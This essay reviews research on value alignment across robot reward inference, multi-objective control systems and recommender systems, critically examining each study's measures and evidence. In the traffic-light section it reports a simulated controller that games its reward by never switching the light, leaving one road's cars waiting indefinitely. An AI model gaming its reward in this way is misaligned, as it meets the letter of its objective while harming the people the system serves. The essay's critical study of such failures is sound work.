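Inferring rewards also requires a model of how people's wants lead to their actions. The usual model assumes that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but their mistakes aren't random. For example, someone who has resolved to eat less sugar may still finish the biscuits every evening and regret it every morning. A robot that assumes near-rational choice will infer that this person values biscuits above their health, and will keep the biscuits stocked.

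More accurate models of human psychology should help, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the errors shrank as the model of the person improved. But Skalse and Abate also show mathematically that if the robot is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. They measure error as the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a distance near 0.5 means the functions are almost unrelated. This result describes the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. Still, researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, so a paper that reports a recovered reward should also report how much that reward changes with the discount rate.

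Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that when an algorithm learns people's wants and their typical mistakes together from the same data, looking for the simplest joint explanation doesn't rule out useless ones. In the biscuit case, the robot can't tell from the evenings alone whether she is pursuing sugar competently or health incompetently. Her regret in the morning would help only if the robot already had some reason to treat regret as better evidence than eating.

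Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and robot share a set of features whose weighted sum gives the reward. They argue that features can be as complex as a neural network can make them, and that newer robots can detect when existing features fail to explain a person's behaviour and ask for new ones. This helps if the behaviour reveals that a feature is missing. But suppose the person with weights (1, 3) also minds noise at night, and the robot's faster motor is loud. If all the test questions are about daytime, the robot can answer every one correctly and still wake her.

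### Asking about the laptop

People can also leave a feature out of their demonstrations because they are busy with something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup over a cluttered table. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. Perhaps she doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps she does and had her hands full. Their model gives the probability of a path as

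P(path) ∝ exp( β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … )

where φ is how much of a feature the path contains, θ is how much she cares about that feature and β is how much attention she paid to it. The model multiplies care by attention, so if either is zero the feature drops out and the predicted paths are the same. More demonstrations of the same kind would not tell the two apart.

The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, names the one it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. Twelve people tested this method on a real Franka arm, so the study is much stronger evidence about human teachers than ChefWorld. Each person gave corrective demonstrations after a bare request, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. Only the explanation improved the learned reward on average,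 by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best paths available. The other two made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. The difference between the explanation and the other two is statistically clear but amounts to about 4 per cent of the scale.

The researchers had told all participants beforehand to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and people. This was a sensible way to compare methods of asking, because any neglect then came from inattention. It also means that the "true" reward function was the researchers' own, so the score measures how well people conveyed assigned objectives. In the study with people, the robot always named the right feature, so only the simulations tested whether it could identify that feature on its own.

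### Letting people say what they mean by "respect"

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked people what an ethical word, such as "respectful", meant to them. In their method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a user watches short clips of an agent's behaviour and explains whether the word applies to each. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user then answers questions about the clips on which the model is least certain. The conversation becomes part of the prompt that the model uses to judge new clips on the user's behalf.

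In the first study, 21 participants judged an agent in a small grid of four orchards, each with its own owner. Together they used 12 features to explain what respect required. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Some features depended on the order of events, such as whether the agent picked up litter before taking an apple, or entered an orchard only after its owner had done the same. A reward function that depends only on the current state can't represent these rules unless the state includes the relevant history.

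Each participant then labelled 50 clips, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the reward models. Models built from the full dialogue predicted people's labels with a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Models built without the reflective part reached 59 per cent, as did neural networks trained separately on 30 labels from each person. A network trained on everybody's labels together reached 48 per cent, which suggests that participants shared no common definition of respect.

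The second study had nine participants and used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. The dialogue again outperformed the version without reflection, by 65 per cent to 53. But simple networks trained on 30 labels per person reached 79 per cent when each person had a separate network and 77 per cent when the labels were pooled. Participants agreed with each other more than in the first study, and the networks were given the relevant features. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree, labels are scarce and nobody knows yet which features matter.

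Blair and colleagues get closer to what people value than the other robot studies do, because participants supplied their own meaning of "respect". Their results also cast doubt on the stable reward function assumed in the cooperative game. Participants' ideas of respect changed as they saw more clips, and several said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. They may have been working out what they already believed, or the language model may have influenced them. Participants labelled the clips after the conversation, so the accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A comparison group that labelled clips without having the conversation would help.

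The researchers did not train an agent on any of the reward models. They cite earlier work in which agents performed about as well as the reward models they were trained on, but an agent trained on a model of respect that is 68 per cent accurate may find the cases where the model is wrong. The shifting definitions of respect support McKinlay and colleagues' view that alignment is an ongoing process.

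### What recent robot papers score

Other recent papers use "alignment" for quite different measurements. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) turns a person's brain responses into rewards for a robot arm. In a simulated task of moving objects around obstacles, this method did much better than training with infrequent rewards and about as well as training with frequent ones, which is useful if nobody wants to write a detailed reward function by hand. But the comparison measures how well the arm learned a task the researchers had set, which is a narrow sense of alignment with a human. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores "preference alignment" in a simulated household agent against a persona assigned to the agent itself, not against any user's values.

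Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, now do the high-level planning for some robots. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten such models, mostly small ones, on 8,707 synthetic household scenes. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot could mop the floor or comfort her. The models chose between written actions and did not control a robot. By default, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy.

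Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. When the instruction matched a model's default choice, the model chose a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time, though it could also have done well on those cases by ignoring the instruction. When the instruction conflicted with the default, the model succeeded only 13 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. This was only partly due to misreading the actions, because even when a model correctly identified the value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction in only 16 to 29 per cent of cases.

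A robot that fails to put privacy first when its owner asks is a real problem, and this test detects that failure without inferring anyone's reward function. Training helped a great deal, raising one small model's score on the conflicting requests from 18 to 78 per cent. However, language models wrote the scenes, predicted how the people in them would react, and extracted from those reactions the value that each action served. Two of the researchers checked the automatic filters against their own judgement, but no residents said whether the chosen action would have respected their privacy. The trained model learned from labels made in the same way as those in the test, so the 78 per cent shows that it can apply the benchmark's concept of privacy, which may not match the resident's.

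## Control: alignment as weighting several objectives

Designers of control systems, which run things like junctions, vehicles and water supplies, more often write the reward function themselves than infer it from human behaviour. If they want the system to respect several values, they often name the values, give each one a numerical reward, combine the rewards with weights and train a program to maximise the total. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) give a reason not to rely on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, when a system does a job that its users never do. Drivers, for example, cannot show a traffic light how to direct traffic.

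### Combining the rewards

With two values, the total reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a)

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two values and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes separate rewards as a popular way to add a moral dimension to reinforcement learning. Most systems then combine the rewards into one number, which lets standard algorithms do the rest.

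*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores 1.8 for time and 2.0 for fuel, and the motorway scores 2.1 for time and 1.2 for fuel, where lower scores are better. The driver gives efficiency, measured by time, twice the weight of sustainability, measured by fuel. The weighted total is 2 × 1.8 + 2.0 = 5.6 for the city route and 2 × 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, because its large saving in fuel outweighs the small loss of time.

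The result depends on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. If the times are converted from hours to minutes, the city route costs 2 × 108 + 2.0 = 218 and the motorway 2 × 126 + 1.2 = 253.2, so the city route now has the lower cost under the same weights. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. A common remedy is to divide each cost by the highest cost in the network, but then the meaning of the weights depends on which other routes exist. For example, adding a very slow road would make every minute count for less.

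### A traffic light that never changes

Korecki and colleagues simulated a junction of two one-way roads, where a controller decides every five seconds which road gets the green light. Suppose its designers want to reduce emissions. Cars emit most when they accelerate from a standstill, so the number of stops is a plausible proxy, and the designers deduct a point for each stop.

The controller learned never to switch the traffic light. Cars on one road never stopped, while cars on the other stopped once and waited forever. This kept the number of stops as low as possible, which was exactly what the controller was rewarded for. Korecki and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. A second controller, trained only to reduce waiting, switched the light constantly. Waits almost disappeared, but cars stopped very often.

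The proposed remedy is to let drivers vote. One program learns to reduce stops and another to reduce waits, and each estimates the future reward from keeping the light as it is and from switching it. A formula called a softmax turns each program's two estimates into scores that add up to 1. The controller then polls the simulated drivers approaching the junction, each of whom wants either fewer stops or shorter waits for everyone. It weights each program's scores by the share of drivers who chose that objective and takes the action with the higher total.

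Suppose 70 per cent of the drivers want fewer stops and 30 per cent want shorter waits:

| | Keep the light | Switch the light |
|---|---|---|
| Score for fewer stops (weight 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score for shorter waits (weight 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Keeping the light as it is scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and switching it scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. The light changes, although most drivers wanted fewer stops, which keeping it would have served better. The minority wins because the choice makes a large difference to waits and only a small one to stops. Korecki and colleagues intended this, since it prevents the controller from severely harming one objective for a small gain on the other. They also tried majority voting, which would give the 70 per cent all the weight and keep the light unchanged.

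The units still matter, even though all the scores lie between 0 and 1. A softmax produces more lopsided scores when the gap between the two estimates is larger, and that gap depends on the reward's units. If the designers had measured waits in a unit ten times as long, the scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would have been about 0.45 and 0.55. With the same votes and traffic, the totals would then be about 0.55 for keeping the light and 0.45 for switching it, which reverses the decision.

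### How well voting worked

Korecki and colleagues tested the voting controller at six levels of traffic, with 100 simulated one-hour runs at each. They compared it with two controllers that each combined both objectives in a single reward function. One function added the penalties for stops and waits with equal weights, and the other multiplied them.

| Traffic | Cars on the two roads | How proportional voting compared |
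|---|---|---|
| Low, unbalanced | 11 and 6 | Worse than the product on both stops and waits |
| Low, balanced | 11 and 11 | Worse than the product on both stops and waits |
| Medium, unbalanced | 22 and 11 | Level with the product |
| Medium, balanced | 22 and 22 | Between the product and the sum |
| High, unbalanced | 32 and 16 | Level with the better of the two on each measure |
| High, balanced | 32 and 32 | Level with the better of the two on each measure |

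Voting was therefore most useful in heavy traffic, but a simpler method beat it when the roads were quiet. Proportional voting did at least as well as majority voting at five of the six levels. At the sixth, it gave fewer stops but longer waits.

The controller with the equally weighted sum, the most instructive case for the weighting approach, also ended up with almost no stops and very long waits. Korecki and colleagues attribute this to badly chosen weights, but in some cases no weights would help. For example, never switching might have a penalty of 0 for stops and 10 for waits, constant switching 10 and 0, and a sensible compromise 6 and 6. With weights of one half each, both extremes have a total penalty of 5 and the compromise has 6. Any other weights that sum to 1 lower the total for one of the extremes and leave the compromise at 6, so no weights would select the compromise.

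The study shows that voting can prevent one kind of reward hacking in a simulation. It provides much weaker evidence about people's values because it had no human participants. The researchers assigned half the cars a preference for fewer stops and half a preference for shorter waits. In the paper's motivating example, drivers stuck at a red light begin to care less about sustainability and vote for shorter waits. In the simulation, each driver's preferences were fixed, so the balance of votes shifted only as different cars arrived. The simulation also left out pedestrians and neighbours, who would breathe the fumes but have no vote.

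Korecki and colleagues conclude that their method aligns well with both preferences. They measured stops, waits and speeds, and checked how often the voting controller chose the same action as each single-objective program. In discussing limitations, they say that it would be valuable to quantify alignment more formally, and that in practice people should choose the available objectives democratically.

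Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, proposed such a formal measure in the same year. It scores each change of state from −1 to 1, according to how much better or worse the new state is by a given value. A rule's alignment is the average score per step, averaged over all the paths the rule allows. In their example, a rule that makes a car always drive slowly scores 0 for safety because the car stays safe. A rule that lets the car drive fast can take it from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and then to an accident (a further −0.4). Over all the possible paths, that rule scores about −0.22.

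The measure ranks the two rules sensibly, but oddly, a crash counts for less after a longer journey because the measure averages over steps. A car that drives safely for 98 steps, becomes unsafe and then crashes would score −0.6 / 100 = −0.006, barely worse than a perfect record. Barez and Torr also chose the figures of −0.2 and −0.4 themselves, so the formula can't be used to determine how bad an accident is. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the measure empirically.

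### Recovering values that researchers wrote

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn the rewards and weights instead of writing them by hand. Their method first uses comparisons between courses of action to learn what each value means, then uses an agent's behaviour to learn how much weight the agent gives to each value. They tested it in two simulations.

The first simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. "Sustainability" means low fuel use, "efficiency" means short travel time, and "comfort" means a low comfort cost, which is higher on faster roads. All three costs depend only on road type and length. For the same distance, a main road has a comfort cost of 30 and a residential street has a comfort cost of 1. Some drivers might find a main road more comfortable than a street full of parked cars, but the researchers did not ask drivers. It is also an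 open question whether travel time is an ethical value.

In the second simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. Actions earn scores for "professionalism", which means following good practice, and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. For example, containing the fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, while suppressing it aggressively with the equipment ready earns 0.6 and 0.5.

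To teach the method what a value means, the researchers gave it pairs of routes or action sequences, each with a number for how much better the first served the value:

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Here A and B are the scores of the first and second members of the pair. If the first scores −1 and the second −2, then y is about 0.73. People would struggle to give such precise judgements, though the paper suggests that ratings on a simple scale could approximate them. In the experiments, a program calculated the judgements from the scores that the method was supposed to discover. It supplied 7,000 comparisons for the roads and 10,000 for the fire.

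The researchers then drew 1,000 random pairs and checked whether the learned scores ranked them as the original scores did, under various weights. The rankings matched 100 per cent of the time for the roads and over 98 per cent of the time for the fire.

These figures show that the algorithm can recover scores that somebody has already written down, but not that the scores capture sustainability or professionalism. The same scores generated both the training data and the correct answers, so the validation is circular as evidence about values. If the researchers had renamed "sustainability" as "patriotism" and changed nothing else, the accuracy would still have been 100 per cent. They wrote the road costs and took the fire scenario from other researchers, and no driver or firefighter judged the results.

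The road test was also easy, because the network that learned each value received the fuel, comfort and time costs as inputs. To learn "sustainability", it only had to learn to output the fuel cost.

The rules for the fire may contain a mistake that the accuracy figure can't reveal, because an algorithm that reproduced the printed formula perfectly would get full marks. According to the text, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the state of the building. But the printed formula for professionalism is 1 minus 0.2 times the intensity of the fire, minus 0.1 if the firefighter's knowledge is good. At an intensity of 2, an evacuation therefore scores 0.6 with poor knowledge and 0.5 with good knowledge, the reverse of what the text describes.

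Testing on invented values is still a reasonable first step. Nobody knows real people's true scores, so there is nothing exact to compare the learned scores with. A method that failed on invented values would hardly be worth testing with people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend to real data, and that they have not yet run experiments with real people's sequences of decisions.

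### Wrong weights, right routes

In the second stage, the method inferred simulated agents' weights from their behaviour. It recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It was less accurate for one simulated driver, who gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The inferred weights were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. They still led to the same choice of routes as the true weights, apart from ties, and ranked 95 per cent of random pairs of routes correctly.

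The researchers explain that fast roads in their network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks much like one who cares about the environment. The same ambiguity affects inverse reinforcement learning in robotics, and it occurred here even though the method had the agents' exact policies rather than a sample of their trips. A navigation app could use the inferred weights safely as long as faster roads also saved fuel. If a new toll road were fast but used more fuel, the app might keep the hurried driver off it because it had wrongly inferred that the driver cares about the environment.

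The method also assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by sorting a society into groups, each with its own weights, but keeps this assumption. It gives medicine as a field where people share these meanings. But when Blair and colleagues asked 21 people what made an agent "respectful", only two relied on the same set of features. If people mean different things by a value, differences in weights will not describe their disagreement.

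The extension does at least include a way to check the assumption. Its measure, called coherence, is the average share of comparisons on which individuals agree with the proposed common meaning of a value. A coherence near 1 would support the assumption. The researchers tested the extension on synthetic environments, so their results don't show how coherent a real population would be.

### Sharing water in a drought

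Weights allow a gain in one value to compensate for any loss in another. Some losses may be unacceptable whatever the gain, and a designer can rule them out with a minimum standard. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, tried such a standard in a simulated drought. A truck carries water to four villages with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants. They score only one value, equity, as 1 minus the Gini index of water per person. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.

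The simplest policy always chose the delivery that would make the distribution most equal at the next step. Its equity averaged 0.71, and it never visited the village of 25 people, because even the smallest delivery, 15,000 litres, would have given each of them 600 litres at once and made the distribution temporarily less equal. A second policy learned to plan ahead and could choose deliveries that made the next step slightly less equal. Its equity averaged 0.842 but once fell below a minimum of 0.7. A third policy also learned to avoid falling below 0.7 and never did so in the main test, though its average was slightly lower, at 0.812. It delivered water to every village.

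Across 1,000 random starting points, the third policy fell below the minimum of 0.7 about 5.6 per cent of the time. A policy trained without either restriction did so only 3.65 per cent of the time and had a higher average. But when the researchers allowed only very small departures from the most equal next step, without retraining, the third policy's rate fell to 3.56 per cent, while the rates of the other learned policies rose to 18 per cent or more.

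The choice of equity score matters more than these differences. The paper argues that no plan should leave people without enough water for basic needs, but it sets the minimum on an equity score equal to one minus the Gini index, which measures only relative shares. If the smallest village had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, the Gini index would be 25 / 2,335, or about 0.01, and the equity score would be 0.99, far above the minimum of 0.7. The score would also be perfect if all four villages were equally short of water. A minimum number of litres per person would protect the smallest village much better, and the paper cites a legal target of 100 litres a day.

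### What the weights in a vehicle refer to

Published weights can also look like moral priorities when they are something else. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a program for a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision by braking. It can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Its reward is

R = 0.3 × safety reward + 0.7 × learned reward

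The learned reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements of which of two outcomes was more ethical. The weights therefore balance built-in safety rules against learned preferences, not one ethical value against another. The researchers rescale the learned reward before combining it with the rules, so its weight of 0.7 doesn't mean it determines 70 per cent of the decisions.

The judgements came from two people the researchers recruited from a college population. The test, however, compared the program with a codebook that always selected the action with the fewest casualties. The program matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent) when its training included the human judgements, while its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent when they were left out. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because 90.3 per cent of 40 is not a whole number, but the difference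 is large.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the program learned this faithfully. The program may instead have learned badly. It never swerved left, although that was the codebook's answer in half of all the scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why it would swerve right but never left. The researchers also describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the human preferences. The accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right because they measure agreement with the codebook, not with the raters.

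The researchers also trained the program on a "Kantian" rule under which the right answer was always to stay on course. It learned the rule reliably, but a program that ignored the scenario and always stayed on course would do just as well, so they treat the result only as a check that their software worked.

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, works in the opposite direction, from a controller's behaviour to the weights it implies. Suppose a car travels at a certain speed, where another kilometre per hour would raise the probability of an accident by 0.0001 and lower the probability of arriving late by 0.01. That speed is the best choice only if an accident counts as 100 times as bad as being late. If it counted for less, the car should go faster, and if it counted for more, the car should slow down. In general,

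w(accident) / w(late) = (fall in the risk of lateness) / (rise in the risk of an accident)

for a small increase in speed. This could help buyers, who seldom know what a manufacturer has told a car to optimise.

Bontempi tested the idea on ten simulated ways of driving 250 kilometres in four hours, and the method placed the aggressive and careful ones in a sensible order. But he knew the probabilities of accidents and delays because he had made them up for the simulation. The method also assumes that the controller is already optimal for some set of weights. If a car drove too fast because of a faulty sensor, the method would attribute its speed to a low weight on accidents.

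Bontempi argues that someone in Naples who accepts a car trained on quiet roads in Arizona implicitly gives less weight to human life than its designers did. This conclusion also depends on the driver knowing how much more dangerous the car is in Naples. Otherwise, accepting the car shows only that the driver trusted it. The simulations had no human participants, so they don't test whether the implied weights match anyone's values.

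### Can people inspect and contest the weights?

The best argument for weighting several objectives is that it makes disagreements visible. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that separate rewards make trade-offs explicit and auditable, whereas a single reward can hide them. A resident who reads that a junction's controller is rewarded only for reducing stops can object that it ignores waiting time. Nobody can make that objection if the reward function is secret, or if the controller has learned its priorities in a form that people can't read. Separate rewards also let engineers run the system with different weights and show people the results.

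The traffic study shows that reading a controller's weights is not enough to judge it. With equal weights for stops and waits, the controller kept stops near zero by making drivers wait a very long time. Equal weights sound fair, and few people at a public meeting would have objected to them. The problem became clear only from the controller's behaviour.

Weights may also reflect how hard an objective is to improve, so reading them as priorities can be a mistake. In an experiment with language models, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusted the weights automatically during training. The model quickly learned to be concise, but accuracy was harder to improve, so its weight kept growing.

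Ghasemi and Crowley accept that combined rewards are sensitive to scale and that separate rewards don't determine which trade-off to choose. Engineers can find the Pareto set, which contains every policy that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. They can discard all other policies without going against anyone's values, as far as the listed objectives capture them. But the set may include both a policy that hardly ever changes the traffic light and one that changes it constantly, and someone still has to choose between them.

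The argument for explicit weights is therefore sound but incomplete. To contest a controller's priorities, people need to know how it measures each value, how much of one value it will give up for another, and what happens when it runs. A driver can learn very little from "stops 0.5, waits 0.5". It would be more useful to say that the controller will make drivers wait an extra 40 seconds to prevent one stop, and that the longest wait in testing was nine minutes. People also need a chance to add objectives. A pedestrian at Korecki and colleagues' junction could not ask for a higher weight on crossing time, because the controller has no reward for it.

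## Recommendation: value to the user and value to the business

The company that chooses what people see in a recommender system also earns money from their attention and their purchases. Papers on recommender systems use "value alignment" in two ways that can conflict. In advertising research, it means making a system favour the ads that bring in more money. In research on social media, it usually means showing people what they or their society would endorse, which may not be what they click on.

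### Value as expected revenue

Advertising platforms often rank ads by eCPM, the revenue they expect from showing an ad a thousand times. If the advertiser pays for each sale, the formula is

eCPM = 1,000 × P(click) × P(purchase after a click) × payment per purchase

Suppose a noodle shop pays the platform £2 per sale. A user has a 2 per cent chance of clicking on its ad and then a 5 per cent chance of buying, so the eCPM is £2. A games company pays £20 per sale, and the same user has a 1 per cent chance of clicking on its ad and then a 2 per cent chance of buying, so the eCPM is £4. The game ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to buy the noodles. The user's interests affect the ranking only in combination with what advertisers will pay.

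*UniVA* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) describes how Tencent built this kind of value into the advertising system of WeChat Channels, a Chinese video service. The system is a generative recommender. Each ad has a three-token identifier, and the model predicts the tokens one at a time from the user's history, much as a language model writes a sentence. In the older design, all three tokens described the ad's content, so ads that looked alike could share an identifier even if their advertisers bid different amounts. UniVA keeps the first two tokens for content and bases the third on the advertiser's bid, industry, campaign goal and target return on investment. Ten game ads that used to share the identifier 0–1071–307 now fall into four groups, numbered 0–1071–91 to 0–1071–94, and the ads within each group have the same bid.

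At each step, the model keeps only a limited number of partial identifiers and discards the rest. A lucrative ad can therefore drop out after the first token if the user seems unlikely to want it. To prevent this, UniVA adds a prediction of revenue to the score of every candidate token:

score = likelihood score + α × predicted return

The engineers set α, the weight given to predicted return when it is added to a token's likelihood score. Suppose one token has a likelihood score of 2.0 and a predicted return of 0.4, and another has a likelihood score of 1.6 and a predicted return of 1.5. The first ranks higher on likelihood alone, but if α is 0.5, the first scores 2.2 and the second 2.35, so the model ranks the second higher. The model learns to predict returns from simulated requests in which eCPM is the reward. If several eligible ads share the final identifier, the system shows the one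 with the highest bid.

The headline result is a 37.04 per cent relative gain in hit rate, the share of test cases where the item a user interacted with next was among the system's top 100. The absolute gain was probably small, about one percentage point if the base was 3 per cent. Hit rates were between 3 and 4 per cent when the researchers compared identifier designs. Nearly half of the relative gain came from enlarging or restructuring the model rather than from adding commercial information.

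Hit rate is an odd measure of commercial value because it counts hits on cheap and expensive items equally. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a version weighted by sales. If two users spend £10 and £90, and the system's list included only the £90 item, the ordinary hit rate is 50 per cent and the weighted one is 90 per cent. The most direct evidence is a live test on 20 per cent of the platform's traffic from 7 to 11 March 2026, in which the total value of sales attributed to ads was 1.5 per cent higher than with the existing system. The researchers give no margin of error.

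Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform, has a score that it explicitly calls a measure of alignment. In *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's engineers present a system called GR4AD-X. They take the ads competing for a place on someone's screen, list the top K by eCPM and the top K by the model's generation score, and calculate

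alignment = number of ads on both lists / K

Suppose 300 ads are competing and K is ten. The ten with the highest eCPM are ads 1 to 10. The model's top ten consists of ads 4, 7 and 9 and seven others with lower eCPM. Three ads are on both lists, so the score is 3/10. The order within each list doesn't affect the score. The engineers then average the score over many requests.

Before the intervention the average was 0.021, meaning the two lists shared roughly one ad in every five requests. The model predicted user behavior well but was almost useless for finding the ads that would pay most. The engineers then trained it to predict the eCPM of partial identifiers and used those predictions when deciding which ones to keep. The score rose to 0.298, or about three shared ads in every ten. Some of this rise follows directly from the new generation score, which includes the model's eCPM predictions.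 The rise shows that the predictions are accurate enough to change which ads are kept.

The full system raised revenue by 3.07 per cent over its predecessor. Better identifiers and a larger model accounted for 2 percentage points of this, and the value alignment methods for the other 1.07. More than half of that 1.07 came from a final reranking step, which the alignment score doesn't cover. The two steps it does cover added 0.49 points while increasing the score fourteenfold. So even if revenue is all that matters, a large change in the alignment score can mean a modest change in revenue.

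Both papers define what they mean by value, measure it and make no ethical claim. Zhang and colleagues list long-term user satisfaction, fairness to advertisers and diversity in the marketplace as goals that UniVA does not explicitly optimise. But because the label is shared, someone looking for evidence that recommenders respect people's values could misread a fourteenfold improvement in "value alignment". McKinlay and colleagues screened out such uses of the term by hand, but a keyword search would include them.

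The methods can also be used for other kinds of value. Zhang and colleagues tested UniVA on Amazon product reviews as well. That data has no bids or ad revenue, so they trained UniVA's value predictions on customers' ratings. The system predicted customers' next purchases better than ten rival methods.

### Why engagement is a poor proxy

Social media companies rarely have a rating for each post, so most rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms want to keep people entertained because they sell advertisers access to their users' attention. That aim is too broad to determine which post to show next, but platforms can predict engagement for every post.

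Engagement is some evidence that a person values a post, but people also engage for other reasons. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that someone may reply to a post because it made her angry, click on it to find out what it is, or watch an addictive video because she can't resist. Ranking by engagement treats all of these as reasons to show more of the same.

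Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 people and, for each person, collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like them.

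Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement algorithm. So the algorithm increased use of the platform while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less.

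*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests why X (formerly Twitter) amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats often reply to argue with these posts, and the algorithm may treat the replies as a sign of interest and show these users more such posts. The data fit this explanation, but no experiment has yet tested whether the replies cause the problem.

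Dropping engagement altogether does not clearly improve ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8 per cent higher than other users did. Platforms have also adjusted engagement ranking for particular subjects. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

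### Inferring value from an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to keep the information in engagement without equating it with value. They treated value as a construct in the psychologist's sense. A user either values a notification from Twitter or doesn't, nobody can observe which, and her behaviour gives evidence of varying strength. Engineers usually choose by hand how many points a click or a reply is worth. The researchers wanted to estimate this from data, using

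P(the user values the item, given everything she did with it)

To do so, they had to assume what one behaviour meant. They chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value. This behaviour is the anchor, because it links all the others to value.

A simplified calculation shows how an anchor works. Suppose users value half of all notifications, and press "See less often" on 2 per cent of them. All those presses must come from the half they don't value, so they press the button on 4 per cent of unvalued notifications. Now take only the notifications that people replied to, and suppose they pressed the button on 0.4 per cent of those. Then

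P(not valued, given a reply) = 0.4% / 4% = 10%

and a reply indicates value with a probability of 90 per cent. If people pressed the button on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they clicked on, the same sum would give 65 per cent for a click.

The sum works only if people who dislike a notification are equally likely to press the button whatever else they do. On Twitter they weren't. Users often opened a notification to see what it was and only then asked to see fewer like it. An early version of the model ignored this and concluded that clicking was a sign of low value. Milli and colleagues then allowed clicking and opening to affect the chance of pressing the button, and the estimates changed a great deal:

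| What the user did | Probability of value, early version | Probability of value, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The final model can also account for combinations of behaviours, which a fixed number of points for each behaviour could not do. Spending a long time in the app is good evidence of value if the user came in through the notification (0.91), but weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked on the notification (0.64).

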